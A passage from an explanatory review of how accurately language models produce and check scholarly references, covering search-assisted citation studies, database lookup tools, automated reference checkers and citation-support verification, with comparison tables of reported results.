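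But memory can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5's training data ended in October 2024, so it shouldn't have remembered papers from 2025 or 2026. Yet for artificial intelligence papers, it got 59.7% of the fields right for 2025 and only 34.6% for 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute this difference to the time search engines take to index new papers. Gemini's accuracy fell by only 9.7 points from popular to recent papers, which also suggests that good search can make up for most of what a model doesn't remember.

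Models that searched more weren't more accurate. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources for each reference, while Gemini consulted only eight. Accuracy was lowest in medicine of the four fields, with 77.7% of details right, compared with 86.8% in materials science and quantum computing. Similarly, the study of invented links found that 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with only 4.0% in mathematics.

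### Copying the record from a database

A program can copy a reference more reliably than a language model can. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote a small tool called clibib, which takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the record without using a language model. The record comes from a server run by the reference manager Zotero, and the server draws on databases such as Crossref and PubMed.

They tried two ways of combining the tool with a model. In the first, the model searched the web for the paper's identifier, passed it to clibib, read the record and wrote the reference, all in one process. Gemini's software didn't allow this combination, so they tested only GPT-5 and Claude this way.

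The second method separated search from revision:

1. The model searches the web and writes a reference as before.
2. A program, not the model, looks the paper up with clibib.
3. The program compares the titles and discards the record if they share too few words.
4. The model receives its old reference and the official record, with no access to search, and merges them field by field. It takes the official details wherever they exist.

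| | No lookup | Lookup while writing | Separate revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, fields right (%) | 81.4 | 86.7 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fields right (%) | 80.4 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fields right (%) | 88.9 | – | 94.9 |
| GPT-5, correct fields damaged (%) | – | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct fields damaged (%) | – | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, correct fields damaged (%) | – | – | 1.0 |

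With separate revision, the three models together got 91.5% of fields right, and 78.3% of their references had no errors. They introduced errors into 0.8% of the fields that had been right before, compared with 4.8% when GPT-5 and Claude looked up records while writing. Those two averages cover different sets of models, but the table shows the same pattern for GPT-5 and Claude individually.

Looking up records while writing fixed 1,277 errors (43% of the total) but made 592 correct fields wrong or missing, which cancelled almost half of the benefit. Damaging even a small share of the correct fields matters, because there are far more of them than wrong ones.

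Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the difference to how many things the model had to do at once. A model may neglect some of its instructions when it has to search, judge results and write at the same time, while comparing two records is easier, and the model has both versions of each field in front of it. Random variation probably contributed too. In the first method the models rewrote every reference from scratch, and even without the tool, a second attempt would get some fields wrong that the first got right. The second method started from the finished reference, so the model could leave the correct fields alone.

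Separate revision also had an advantage unrelated to the order of the steps. The program in step 2 looked papers up by the web address or DOI already stored in the test data, while the models in the first method had to find these themselves. This should matter most where a model had confused two papers, which is where GPT-5 improved most. Looking up records while writing corrected 15.1% of the details it had taken from the wrong source, and separate revision corrected 57.1%. A user who has only a title would probably see a smaller gain.

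The official records used for grading came largely from the same Zotero server, which could also have inflated the scores. When Rao and Callison-Burch left out materials science, the only field where they had no other database to check against, the gain rose from 8.0 to 9.8 points. This makes a large bias less likely, though many of the remaining quantum computing papers had no second source either.

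The lookup fails if the databases don't contain the paper. When GPT-5 and Claude used clibib themselves, 11.1% of their lookups found nothing. The rate was 14.7% for recent papers, the group that most needed correcting. It was 18.2% in artificial intelligence, where many papers appear only as preprints or at workshops.

A user who already has the DOI may not need a language model for this task. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an earlier experiment by Szeider, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions. When software exported the chosen records directly from the DBLP database, 82.7% of the references were perfect, compared with 28.2% when the model used web search.

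### Why one large test found no benefit

Xu and colleagues got a much less encouraging result in *GHOSTCITE* when they compared runs with and without search. On average, 52.65% of references were invalid without search and 54.78% with it. They conclude that the errors reflect a basic limit of the models' knowledge of the literature.

| Model | Invalid, search off (%) | Invalid, search on (%) |
|---|---|---|
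| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 14.68 | 13.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.43 | 22.25 |
| GPT-5 | 42.54 | 58.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.67 | 59.26 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (ByteDance) | 75.78 | 94.50 |
| ERNIE-4.5 (Baidu) | 75.77 | 68.12 |

For nine of the 13 models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that the search setting had little effect and that the models may not have really searched, since even a poor search normally changes which papers a model lists. Xu and colleagues ran all the models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, and they caution that its settings may not match each developer's full search system.

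The prompt also discouraged searching. The model had to give an exact number of references "based on your knowledge" of the field and could not return an empty answer. A model that follows these instructions has little reason to search, and if it can't recall enough papers, it has to invent the rest. Xu and colleagues also turned on step-by-step reasoning and search together, so the large increases for GPT-5 and the ByteDance model could have come from either.

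The other studies differ in what they asked for and what they counted as an error.

| | Xu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Rao and Callison-Burch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | List 10 to 30 references for a field | List titles that a given paper might cite | Give the full reference for a named paper |
| Search | A setting that allowed the model to search | A program put papers into the prompt | The developers' own search, used for 97.4% of papers |
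| Error | No matching title | No such paper | Any wrong or missing field |
| Compared with no search | Yes | Yes | No |

Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test any models without search, so their 83.6% doesn't show how much search helped. They point to much lower accuracy in earlier studies, but those used older models and different tasks. Zheng and colleagues' comparison is the most relevant to *GHOSTCITE*, and in it invented titles fell by about half with search. Both studies used some of the same models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The important difference is probably that Zheng and colleagues' program gave the model the search results, whereas Xu and colleagues left the model to fetch them.

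The results also depend on how a model behaves when search is off. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) tested models on research-level mathematics without internet access. Models released in 2026, such as DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, cited far more works than their 2025 predecessors. So the number of fabricated references per answer rose in every pair of old and new models it compared, even where the fabricated share of references did not.

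Their explanation, which they call a conjecture, is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, so the models learn to cite sources and invent them when they can't search. If so, comparing a recent model with and without search may exaggerate the benefit of search, because part of the difference comes from training that makes the model invent more references without it. It would also mean that a user who switches search off could get more invented references from a newer model than from an older one.

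None of these three comparisons includes a model from the second half of 2026. Topaz and colleagues tested models released up to May of that year, but without search. Newer models may well retain more of the established literature from training and copy records more accurately. But training can't include papers that appear after it ends, so references to the latest work will still depend on how quickly search engines and databases list that work.

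## How do automatic checkers decide whether a reference is real?

Programs that check references depend on the same databases as programs that suggest them. Xu and colleagues built a checker called CiteVerifier for *GHOSTCITE* and used it on the references their 13 models wrote and on 2.2 million references in published papers.

### From a PDF to a verdict

CiteVerifier starts by splitting each reference into its title, authors, year and venue, using a program called GROBID. It then tries several sources, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, and stops at the first match:

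1. It looks in a local store of references it has already checked.
2. It searches a downloaded copy of the computer science index DBLP, and then Google Scholar.
3. It searches the web, which can turn up technical reports and very new papers.
4. It has a language model read the original reference again, in case GROBID misread it, and repeats the search with the corrected details.

CiteVerifier classifies a reference as invalid only if all four steps fail. This protects papers missing from one database, but a false entry in any one source can get a false reference accepted.

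The second reading is there because programs often misread reference lists in PDFs. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID sometimes extracted only about 10 of 50 references when a list ran over several pages. In a test by Li and colleagues, a rule-based parser got 85.6% of author lists right. Having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.

### Comparing two titles

CiteVerifier compares only titles. It uses the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. The similarity of titles a and b is

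similarity = 1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|)

where d is the edit distance and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the titles in characters. CiteVerifier accepts a reference if the best match it finds scores above 0.9.

The title of one ICLR 2020 paper is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that call it "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". Ignoring capitals, turning the real title into the wrong one takes 16 deletions ("data processing" and a space) and 17 insertions (a space and "under data shift"). The longer title has 78 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 33/78, or 0.58. The table compares this with three smaller, made-up errors in the same title.

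| Error in the title | Edits | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainty" instead of "Uncertainty" | 2 | 0.97 | Accepted |
| "Simple" left out | 7 | 0.91 | Accepted |
| "Processing" left out | 11 | 0.86 | Flagged |
| The wrong title in the 16 papers | 33 | 0.58 | Flagged |

As in entity matching, a title can still pass the check when a two-letter change reverses the meaning of a word. It takes fewer wrong characters to make a short title fail. Three wrong characters in a 25-character title lower the similarity to 0.88.

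### Why the threshold is 0.9

Xu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.9 by comparing references in published papers with references written by models. Only 0.4% of the references in published papers scored 0.9 or less, mostly because of scanning errors, hyphens and typos, so the threshold rejects very few real references. Of the references written by models, 50.3% scored 0.9 or less.

Xu and colleagues hand-checked 400 model-written references that CiteVerifier had accepted, and all of them were real. This is better evidence of how well the threshold catches invented references than the 50.3% figure. That figure doesn't show how many the threshold catches, because they used the same threshold to decide which of the models' references were invalid.

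Even 0.4% of the 2,199,409 references in the published papers is about 8,800 alarms. If only a few hundred references are really invalid, nearly all of these alarms are false. Any checker that looks for something rare has this problem, however good it is at telling real references from false ones.

A stricter matching threshold leaves more references to check by hand. Bienz and colleagues accepted only exact matches, which left about 5 to 10 references per paper to check, or between 1,800 and 3,500 for the 353 papers they examined from 2025. Xu and colleagues had to check a similar total for 56,381 papers.

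### Auditing 56,381 papers

Those papers came from eight conferences. After Xu and colleagues filtered out text-extraction errors, 2,530 flagged references remained. This is far fewer than 8,800, so the filter probably removed most of the low-scoring references. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for the remaining works, checking each reference at least twice.

| Result of the search by hand | References | Share |
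|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| Not an academic work, such as a website or a code repository | 490 | 19.4% |
| Invalid | 739 | 29.2% |

The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The assistants could not trace 603 of these references, and the other 136 had seriously wrong details, such as a different title. Seven in ten of CiteVerifier's flags were false alarms, but it reduced the number of references the assistants had to check from 2.2 million to 2,530.

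One of the untraceable references is to an article on using heat images to find malicious changes in computer chips. The article appears only in Google Scholar's citation records, and its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. Xu and colleagues suspect that some references like this one point to internal or restricted documents.

Xu and colleagues also checked a sample of 400 references that CiteVerifier had accepted and found no invalid ones. But a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would mean around 16,000 missed references. The count of 739 invalid references is therefore a minimum, as they acknowledge.

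Other audits had even more false alarms. In computing education, Denny and colleagues confirmed that 30 of 464 suspicious references were hallucinated. Sakai and colleagues, who used the same formula and threshold as CiteVerifier, found a false reference in 5% of papers with one flag, 14% of those with two and 41% of those with three. Extraction errors seldom produce several flags in one paper, so it makes sense to check papers with many flags first. But ignoring papers with a single flag would have missed 123 of the 295 papers with a confirmed false reference.

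Skipping the check by hand can produce an alarming and misleading figure. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, examined 5,514 references in 50 survey papers on AI and reported that 17% were "phantoms" that led to no existing work. By the paper's own breakdown, 78.5% of these phantoms were matching failures caused by garbled PDF text. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. A later version has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

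### Real titles with false authors

Denny and colleagues found a reference that gives the title and conference of a real paper but names four people who didn't write it. It also gives 974 as the starting page, but no paper in the proceedings starts there. CiteVerifier would have accepted the reference because the title is real.

References that pass a title check but list the wrong authors may be fairly common. In the 2025 papers that Bienz and colleagues examined, 46 references had more than half of the author names wrong. At most 38 of these could have had invented or reworded titles, so at least eight would pass a title check.

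Comparing authors as well would catch these cases, but it creates new false alarms because databases record names differently. Li and colleagues describe an author who appears as "Kate" in one place and "Katherine" in another. Their checker, CiteTracer, labels such cases "potential" and leaves them for a person to decide.

### Errors that spread

According to Google Scholar, 220 works have cited the AugMix paper under the wrong title. Xu and colleagues traced the error to OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, where a button that generates references gave the wrong title. Authors who copied that title may still have read the paper.

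Checkers can also miss errors that many papers have copied. If enough papers cite a work under a false title, a checker that searches the web may find that title in their reference lists and count it as a match. This can happen even when the work doesn't exist, as with the invented ACL paper in Google Scholar.

Databases also list real papers incorrectly. Sakai and colleagues found that Semantic Scholar had cut one title short, to "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", so a reference copied correctly from it failed to match the arXiv record. For a report on safe exploration by OpenAI researchers, both Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar left out the first author, Alex Ray. Many authors rely on these records, and 72.6% of respondents in Xu and colleagues' survey usually got their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button.

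Requiring a match in two databases would help, but databases often copy from one another. OpenAlex, for example, takes records from Crossref, PubMed and arXiv, so it can repeat their errors. The original publication is the safest source. To confirm that a supposed 2021 conference paper called "Heimdallr" didn't exist, Xu and colleagues checked the conference's complete proceedings.

### Can a language model judge references?

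Xu and colleagues tested whether chatbots could tell if a reference is real, which would be simpler than searching several databases. They gave each of their 13 models 100 references from the audit, half valid and half invalid. On average the models were right 38% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only ERNIE-4.5 beat chance, scoring 56% by calling almost every reference invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

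Guessing would give results near chance, so results below chance may mean that the examples were unusually misleading. Some invalid references in the audit looked right because they were slightly wrong versions of famous papers, and many of the valid references that people had checked by hand were hard to find.

Newer models are much better at judging whether a reference is real. In *HALLMARK*, Kim and colleagues tested models on 1,119 references, most of them genuine or altered references to machine-learning papers. The models in the table had no search tools.

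| Model | False references caught (%) | Real references wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6 | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1 | 70.2 |

Almost every model had the most trouble with references with another paper's author list or a title that differed from the real one by a word or two. Recognizing either error requires exact knowledge of the paper.

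False alarms remain the main obstacle. If 2% of references are false, as Kim and colleagues assume, then among 1,000 references Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag 18 of the 20 false ones and about 158 real ones. Only one in ten flagged references would be false. In the papers that Xu and colleagues audited, only about one reference in 3,000 was known to be invalid. At that rate, about one in 500 flagged references would be false.

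Papers published after a model's training are even harder to check. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of real references to papers from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 7.3% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12.0%, but both had later training data and may have recognised some of the papers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised more false alarms when it could look references up in databases. With this access, it caught 99.0% of the false references but also flagged 43.1% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues explain that models with lookup tools tend to flag a reference as soon as one search finds nothing, even though every database lacks some real papers. They recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or a record contradicts it, and sending other doubtful cases to a person.

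They also ran their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater, first and passed only the cases it couldn't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combination caught 99.0% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. Because they developed the program alongside the test, they treat this result as an upper limit on performance elsewhere.

GPT-5.5 did well in Li and colleagues' test, which let models answer "potential" when the evidence was unclear. Given structured reference records, it caught 96.7% of the false references and labeled 5.9% of the real ones as hallucinated. But it rarely answered "potential", and it labeled 174 of the 271 deliberately ambiguous references as hallucinated.

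### CiteAudit and CheckIfExist

*CiteAudit*, by Shi and colleagues, describes a checker that searches the web for a reference, then turns to Google Scholar and publishers' pages if it needs more evidence. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, compares the reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier with what the search found. On references collected from real manuscripts, the checker caught 444 of 467 false ones and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 real ones.

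General models did worse on the same references, and their results varied greatly between tests. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in Shi and colleagues' first test, but 1,379 of the 2,889 in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 94% of the real references in the first test and 26% in the second. These false-alarm rates are inconsistent, although Shi and colleagues describe the two tests as consistent. A model's score on one collection of references is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

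CheckIfExist is a free web tool that searches Crossref, with more than 140 million works, then Semantic Scholar, with more than 200 million, and OpenAlex. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, explains how it combines the evidence. If the title is a good match (above 80%) but the authors are not (below 90%), the tool calculates

confidence = title score − 0.5 × (100 − author score)

A reference with a perfect title and half its authors right scores 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 75. The tool then deducts more points for problems such as names that aren't in any database, which lets it catch false authors that CiteVerifier would miss.

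Abbonato reports no test of CheckIfExist's accuracy, but Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested it on 104 references they had checked by hand. It caught 31 of the 33 problematic references and wrongly flagged 34 of the 71 sound ones.

The program's way of comparing authors may cause some of the false alarms. According to Abbonato's outline, when a reference needs a closer check, the program confirms an author only if all three databases list that person. If OpenAlex lacks the paper, the program therefore marks every author as possibly fabricated.

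| Checker | Where it searches | What it compares | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteVerifier | DBLP, Google Scholar, web | Title | Unknown | 1,791 of about 2.2 million (0.08%), after filtering |
| CiteAudit | Web, Google Scholar, publishers' pages | Title, authors, venue, year, identifier | 444 of 467 (95%) | 149 of 2,889 (5%) |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | Title, authors, journal, year, identifier | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |

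CiteVerifier's low rate counts websites and other non-academic sources as real references. Each row also comes from a different set of references. The figures for CheckIfExist are the least certain because Badalova and Mayr's set came from only three documents, one of which supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references.

The other four tools that Badalova and Mayr tested also raised many false alarms. One of them, *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), is designed to run in seconds on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. It searches downloaded copies of only three indexes, all strongest in computing and related fields. It wrongly flagged 20 of the 71 sound references, the fewest of the five tools, but missed 15 of the 33 problematic ones.

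RefChecker, which searches five databases and the web, caught 32 of the 33 but wrongly flagged 36 sound references. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Phantom References* that running it on one conference's papers cost about $0.04 per paper. At that rate, checking every paper in Xu and colleagues' audit would cost roughly $2,300. Most of the expense is labor, since someone still has to look up every flagged reference before accusing an author of inventing it.

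## How can one test whether a cited paper supports the sentence?

In 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a letter by Porter and Jick that many later authors cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a well-known example of citations that misrepresent their source. Because the letter exists, one can find the error only by comparing the letter with the sentence that cites it.

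Programs that attempt this test usually work out what the sentence claims about the cited paper, then search the paper for relevant passages and judge whether those passages support the claim.

### From a citing sentence to a verdict

A citing sentence often makes several claims and may cite several papers. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that helps peer reviewers check citations. One example is a sentence in which one method "achieves 95%" and another runs in 10 milliseconds, with a separate reference for each. The tool matches each half to its own reference. Otherwise it would search the paper on the first method for the second method's running time, find nothing, and flag a correct citation.

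He and colleagues have a language model rewrite the sentence before the search. The model first removes anything the citing authors added, such as their motives or a comparison with their own results. It then makes "The study" the subject and joins the remaining claims with "and", so one verdict covers them. Other systems judge each claim separately. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for this in medicine, where a long answer can contain many claims and a doctor needs to trace each one to its source.

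The search has to pick a few relevant sentences out of several hundred. In He and colleagues' system, a language model selects up to ten. The model sometimes shortens or rewords them, so another program looks for each one in the paper's text and discards any it can't find, which is fewer than 0.1% of them. RefVerifier instead gives the whole paper to the model GPT-5.6 Terra, which picks the passages and reaches a verdict in one step.

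Besides "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed", many tools have a "partially supported" verdict for claims that go further than the paper, as overgeneralised summaries do. This is a minor error in the classification used by He and colleagues, who count a citation as a major error if the paper contradicts the claim, never discusses it, or gives different figures.

### A sentence that reverses a finding

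In the fictitious study by Hale and Brandt, metformin lowered blood sugar in old mice but did not lengthen their lives. Suppose a model writes, "Metformin lowered the blood sugar and body weight of old mice and lengthened their lives (Hale and Brandt, 2019)." The reference is correct, and every entity in the sentence appears in the paper. The table shows what the three steps should produce.

| Claim | Most relevant passage in the paper | Verdict |
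|---|---|---|
| Metformin lowered the blood sugar of old mice | "Fasting glucose was 18% lower in treated mice than in controls." | Supported |
| Metformin lowered the body weight of old mice | "We adjusted each dose to body weight." | Not addressed |
| Metformin lengthened the lives of old mice | "Median survival was 27 months in both groups." | Contradicted |

The judging step catches the reversal, because treated mice that lived longer could not have had the same median survival as the others. But this works only if the earlier steps were done correctly. For example, if the program judges the whole sentence at once, it may answer "partially supported" because the claim about blood sugar is true.

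A poor search is an even greater risk. The decisive passage shares no words with the claim about longer lives, but the paper's introduction might mention that "metformin lengthens the lives of roundworms". A search for shared words would rank that sentence first, and a judge that saw only the introduction might accept the claim.

Word overlap is also useless for judging whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap in vocabulary between claims and passages was about 6%, whether the passage supported the claim or refuted it.

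### Entailment models and model judges

An entailment model, the kind that Falke and colleagues used to rank summaries, takes a passage and a claim and estimates how likely the passage is to entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. These models are small and need little compute, but many can process only about a page at a time, so the result depends heavily on the search finding the right passage.

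A model judge is a general language model that receives written instructions, the claim and the evidence, which can be the whole paper. It returns a verdict and usually an explanation. The instructions can define partial support or relax the criteria in certain cases. RefVerifier's instructions, for example, relax them when the citing authors used cautious wording such as "may indicate".

Early work on such checks dealt with news. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, had no large collection of false summaries to train on, so they made false sentences by taking true ones from news articles and negating them or swapping their names, numbers and pronouns. To get true examples in different words, they translated some sentences into another language and back.

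A model called FactCC, trained on the results, reached 74% accuracy on 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, counting true and false sentences equally. The same kind of model trained on general entailment or fact-checking data reached about 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

In 2020, Wadden and colleagues applied the task to science with SciFact, a set of claims that people had compared with paper abstracts. Developers still use it to test checkers. Citation-Integrity, a 2024 set of biomedical citations, uses full papers in which people have marked the relevant passages.

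When Mocan and colleagues gave RefVerifier the right passages and counted "partially supported" as supported, its verdicts matched SciFact's labels for 91% of claims and Citation-Integrity's for 72%. They say the second score is lower because Citation-Integrity includes subtler faults, such as oversimplification, as well as the clear contradictions found in SciFact. When the tool had to find the passage itself, the right one was among its top three for 98% of claims in abstracts, but for only 68% in full papers.

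### One set of answers, several error rates

Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 SciFact claims. The checkers included DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model; GPT-4o, used as a judge; and AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to judge citations.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90 | 54 |
| OpenScholar's own check | 50 | 92 |
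| GPT-4o | 46 | 92 |
| RAGAS | 30 | 96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25 | 97 |

These checkers differ mainly in strictness. AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI also give each claim a score, and all three were about equally likely to score a supported claim above an unsupported one (AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90). With a different cut-off, the lenient checker would behave much like the strict ones.

Published error rates depend heavily on how strict the checker is. Goo and colleagues ran all five checkers on the same answers from research agents, and the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The checkers also flagged different citations. In a sample of 300 sentences, one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. A report that "5% of citations are unsupported" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the checker.

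Error rates from one collection may not apply to another. DeBERTa-NLI rejected three quarters of the supported claims in SciFact. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 75% of the citations in the agents' answers, but it flagged no more than 18%. The agents' sentences must have been much easier to judge, perhaps because they stayed close to the wording of their sources.

Goo and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off with the help of citations that people have already found to be unsupported. A checker scores n of these, and a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share α of unsupported citations, it sets the cut-off at the score in position

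k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.1, k is 90, so the program flags every citation that scores no higher than the 90th. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions before, between or after the 99 scores. In 90 of them the program will flag it.

This guarantee holds only if new errors resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set a cut-off using claims paired with the wrong passage from the right paper. It should have caught 90% of errors, but it caught only 37% of the unsupported claims in SciFact. Those claims were harder to catch because the cited text was on the right topic. Setting the cut-off with similarly difficult examples restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more false alarms.

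### How the tools do on real papers

He and colleagues collected 1,444 citations from information science, and three experts labelled each as accurate, a minor error or a major error. The experts' agreement had a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then trained nine small language models to give the same verdicts and varied the evidence that the models received. The table shows their average F1 score on 144 test citations. The score gives each of the three verdicts equal weight, so a model can't do well by calling everything accurate.

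| Evidence | Relevant sentences found (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract only | – | 0.444 |
| Full text, keyword search with the original sentence | 38 | 0.425 |
| Full text, language model search with the original sentence | 50 | 0.439 |
| Full text, language model search with the rewritten sentence | 64 | 0.551 |
| Sentences chosen by experts | All | 0.550 |

The models did no better with either of the weaker searches of the full paper than with the abstract alone. With the best search, they did as well as with the experts' selection, even though the search missed a third of the relevant sentences. This may be because the experts' selections contained some repetition.

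Among the general models used as judges, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano did best, with F1 scores of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best small model. Several other general models did worse than nearly all the small models. GPT-5-mini had also rewritten the sentences and chosen the evidence, which may have given it an advantage as a judge. A score of 0.69 is good enough for picking out citations that a person should check, which is the use He and colleagues recommend. This screening costs about one cent per citation.

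Mocan and colleagues tested RefVerifier on 145 pairs of citing sentences and references from eight manuscripts. Its verdict matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most mismatches, the annotator chose "supported" and the tool chose "partially supported". Nearly all the citations were sound, so a program that always answered "supported" might have scored just as well. The test therefore shows that the tool is cautious, but not how many false citations it would catch.

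Planting errors in papers is a better way to find that out. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) altered sentences that cite other papers in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. They planted three such errors in each preprint, ranging from a slightly wrong number to a reversed conclusion. Their own system, Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics. None of the 11 other systems caught more than 26.7%. One of them, the coding agent Claude Code, could have downloaded papers from arXiv but, according to its logs, never did.

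In machine learning, Skepthical caught 53.3% of the errors, while three systems that were not required to read the cited papers caught between 57.8% and 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models' training covered that literature well enough for them to detect many errors without the papers. General knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the 45 errors in machine learning, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of 45 in astrophysics, so reading the source matters most for little-known papers.

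Skepthical raised few false alarms. On unaltered papers, a panel made up mostly of language models judged 2.8% of its criticisms in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning to be false. These figures cover all its criticisms, not only those about citations. But Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors, so a paper may contain citation errors even if such a tool reports none.

### Medical chatbots compared with medical authors

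Unsupported citations can be especially harmful in medicine, where patients may act on what they read. SourceCheckup, an earlier project, tested whether the sources that language models cited supported their medical statements. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that the project found that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had looked up its sources.

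*Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (Ekenci and Altan, November 2026) used human judges instead of a program. Ekenci and Altan put 61 patients' questions to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna and then asked it for references. Two reviewers compared each of the 228 sources with the statements it was meant to support. They found that 86.4% fully supported the statements, 11.0% partly supported them, and 2.6% (six sources) did not. None of the references was fabricated.

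One of the six was a study comparing two doses of radiotherapy, which ChatGPT had cited for a comparison between radiotherapy and surveillance (monitoring patients without further treatment). Twenty months earlier, GPT-4o had cited no completely unsupportive sources, but 19.9% of its sources gave only partial support. The overall improvement was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.050).

Human authors make such mistakes too. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies of about 32,000 "quotations", meaning any statements that an author attributes to a source. It estimates that 16.9% were wrong in some way. In 8.0%, the source did not support the claim at all or the citing author seriously misrepresented it, and 7.8% contained minor errors. In one minor error, an author referred to 42 patients when the source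 described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The 16.9% also includes statements that authors attributed to a review article instead of the original study.

These rates have not changed since the 1980s. An earlier analysis, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), reported a higher total of 25.4%, but some of the older studies had counted references rather than quotations, and authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas adjusted for this, the total for the earlier studies was 17.0%.

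| | No support or serious error (%) | Partial support or minor error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of medical papers (Baethge and Jergas) | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| ChatGPT-5.6 Luna (Ekenci and Altan) | 2.6 | 11.0 |

On these figures, the chatbot's citations were less likely than those of medical authors to give no support at all. The comparison is rough because the chatbot was answering common questions about a disease that has detailed guidelines, while the medical authors were writing research papers. Ekenci and Altan also counted sources rather than statements, so a source that failed to support one of several statements counted as partial support. Still, the human error rate is high enough that a machine error rate of 10% or 15% does not by itself show that machines cite less accurately than people.

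### What a checker cannot read

A checker needs the text of the cited paper, and much of the literature is behind paywalls. RefVerifier found the full text of 57.6% of 992 references. The share was 86% in computer science and 35% in biomedicine. Of the papers it couldn't get, more than half had no free copy online. In some cases it retrieved only the free first pages of a paper and reported "not supported", when it should have warned that the rest was missing.

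An abstract is often not enough to show whether a paper supports a claim. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) examined 1,857 pairs of claims and cited papers from a database on *Dictyostelium*, a slime mould. The abstract supported the full claim in 44% of pairs and only its core in another 35%. In the remaining 21% it was not sufficient, although the database's curators had chosen the paper as their source. A language model helped assign these labels, so the percentages are approximate. A checker that has only abstracts should treat "not addressed" as a reason to get the full paper, not as an error by the author.

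A library subscription lets AI agents search more papers, though not all of them. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, had two AI agents look for 102 known articles that mention a particular weather pattern. After the researchers logged in to their university library, one agent found 82 articles, up from 42, and the other found 79, up from 15. Some older articles remained unsearchable because they exist online only as scanned images.

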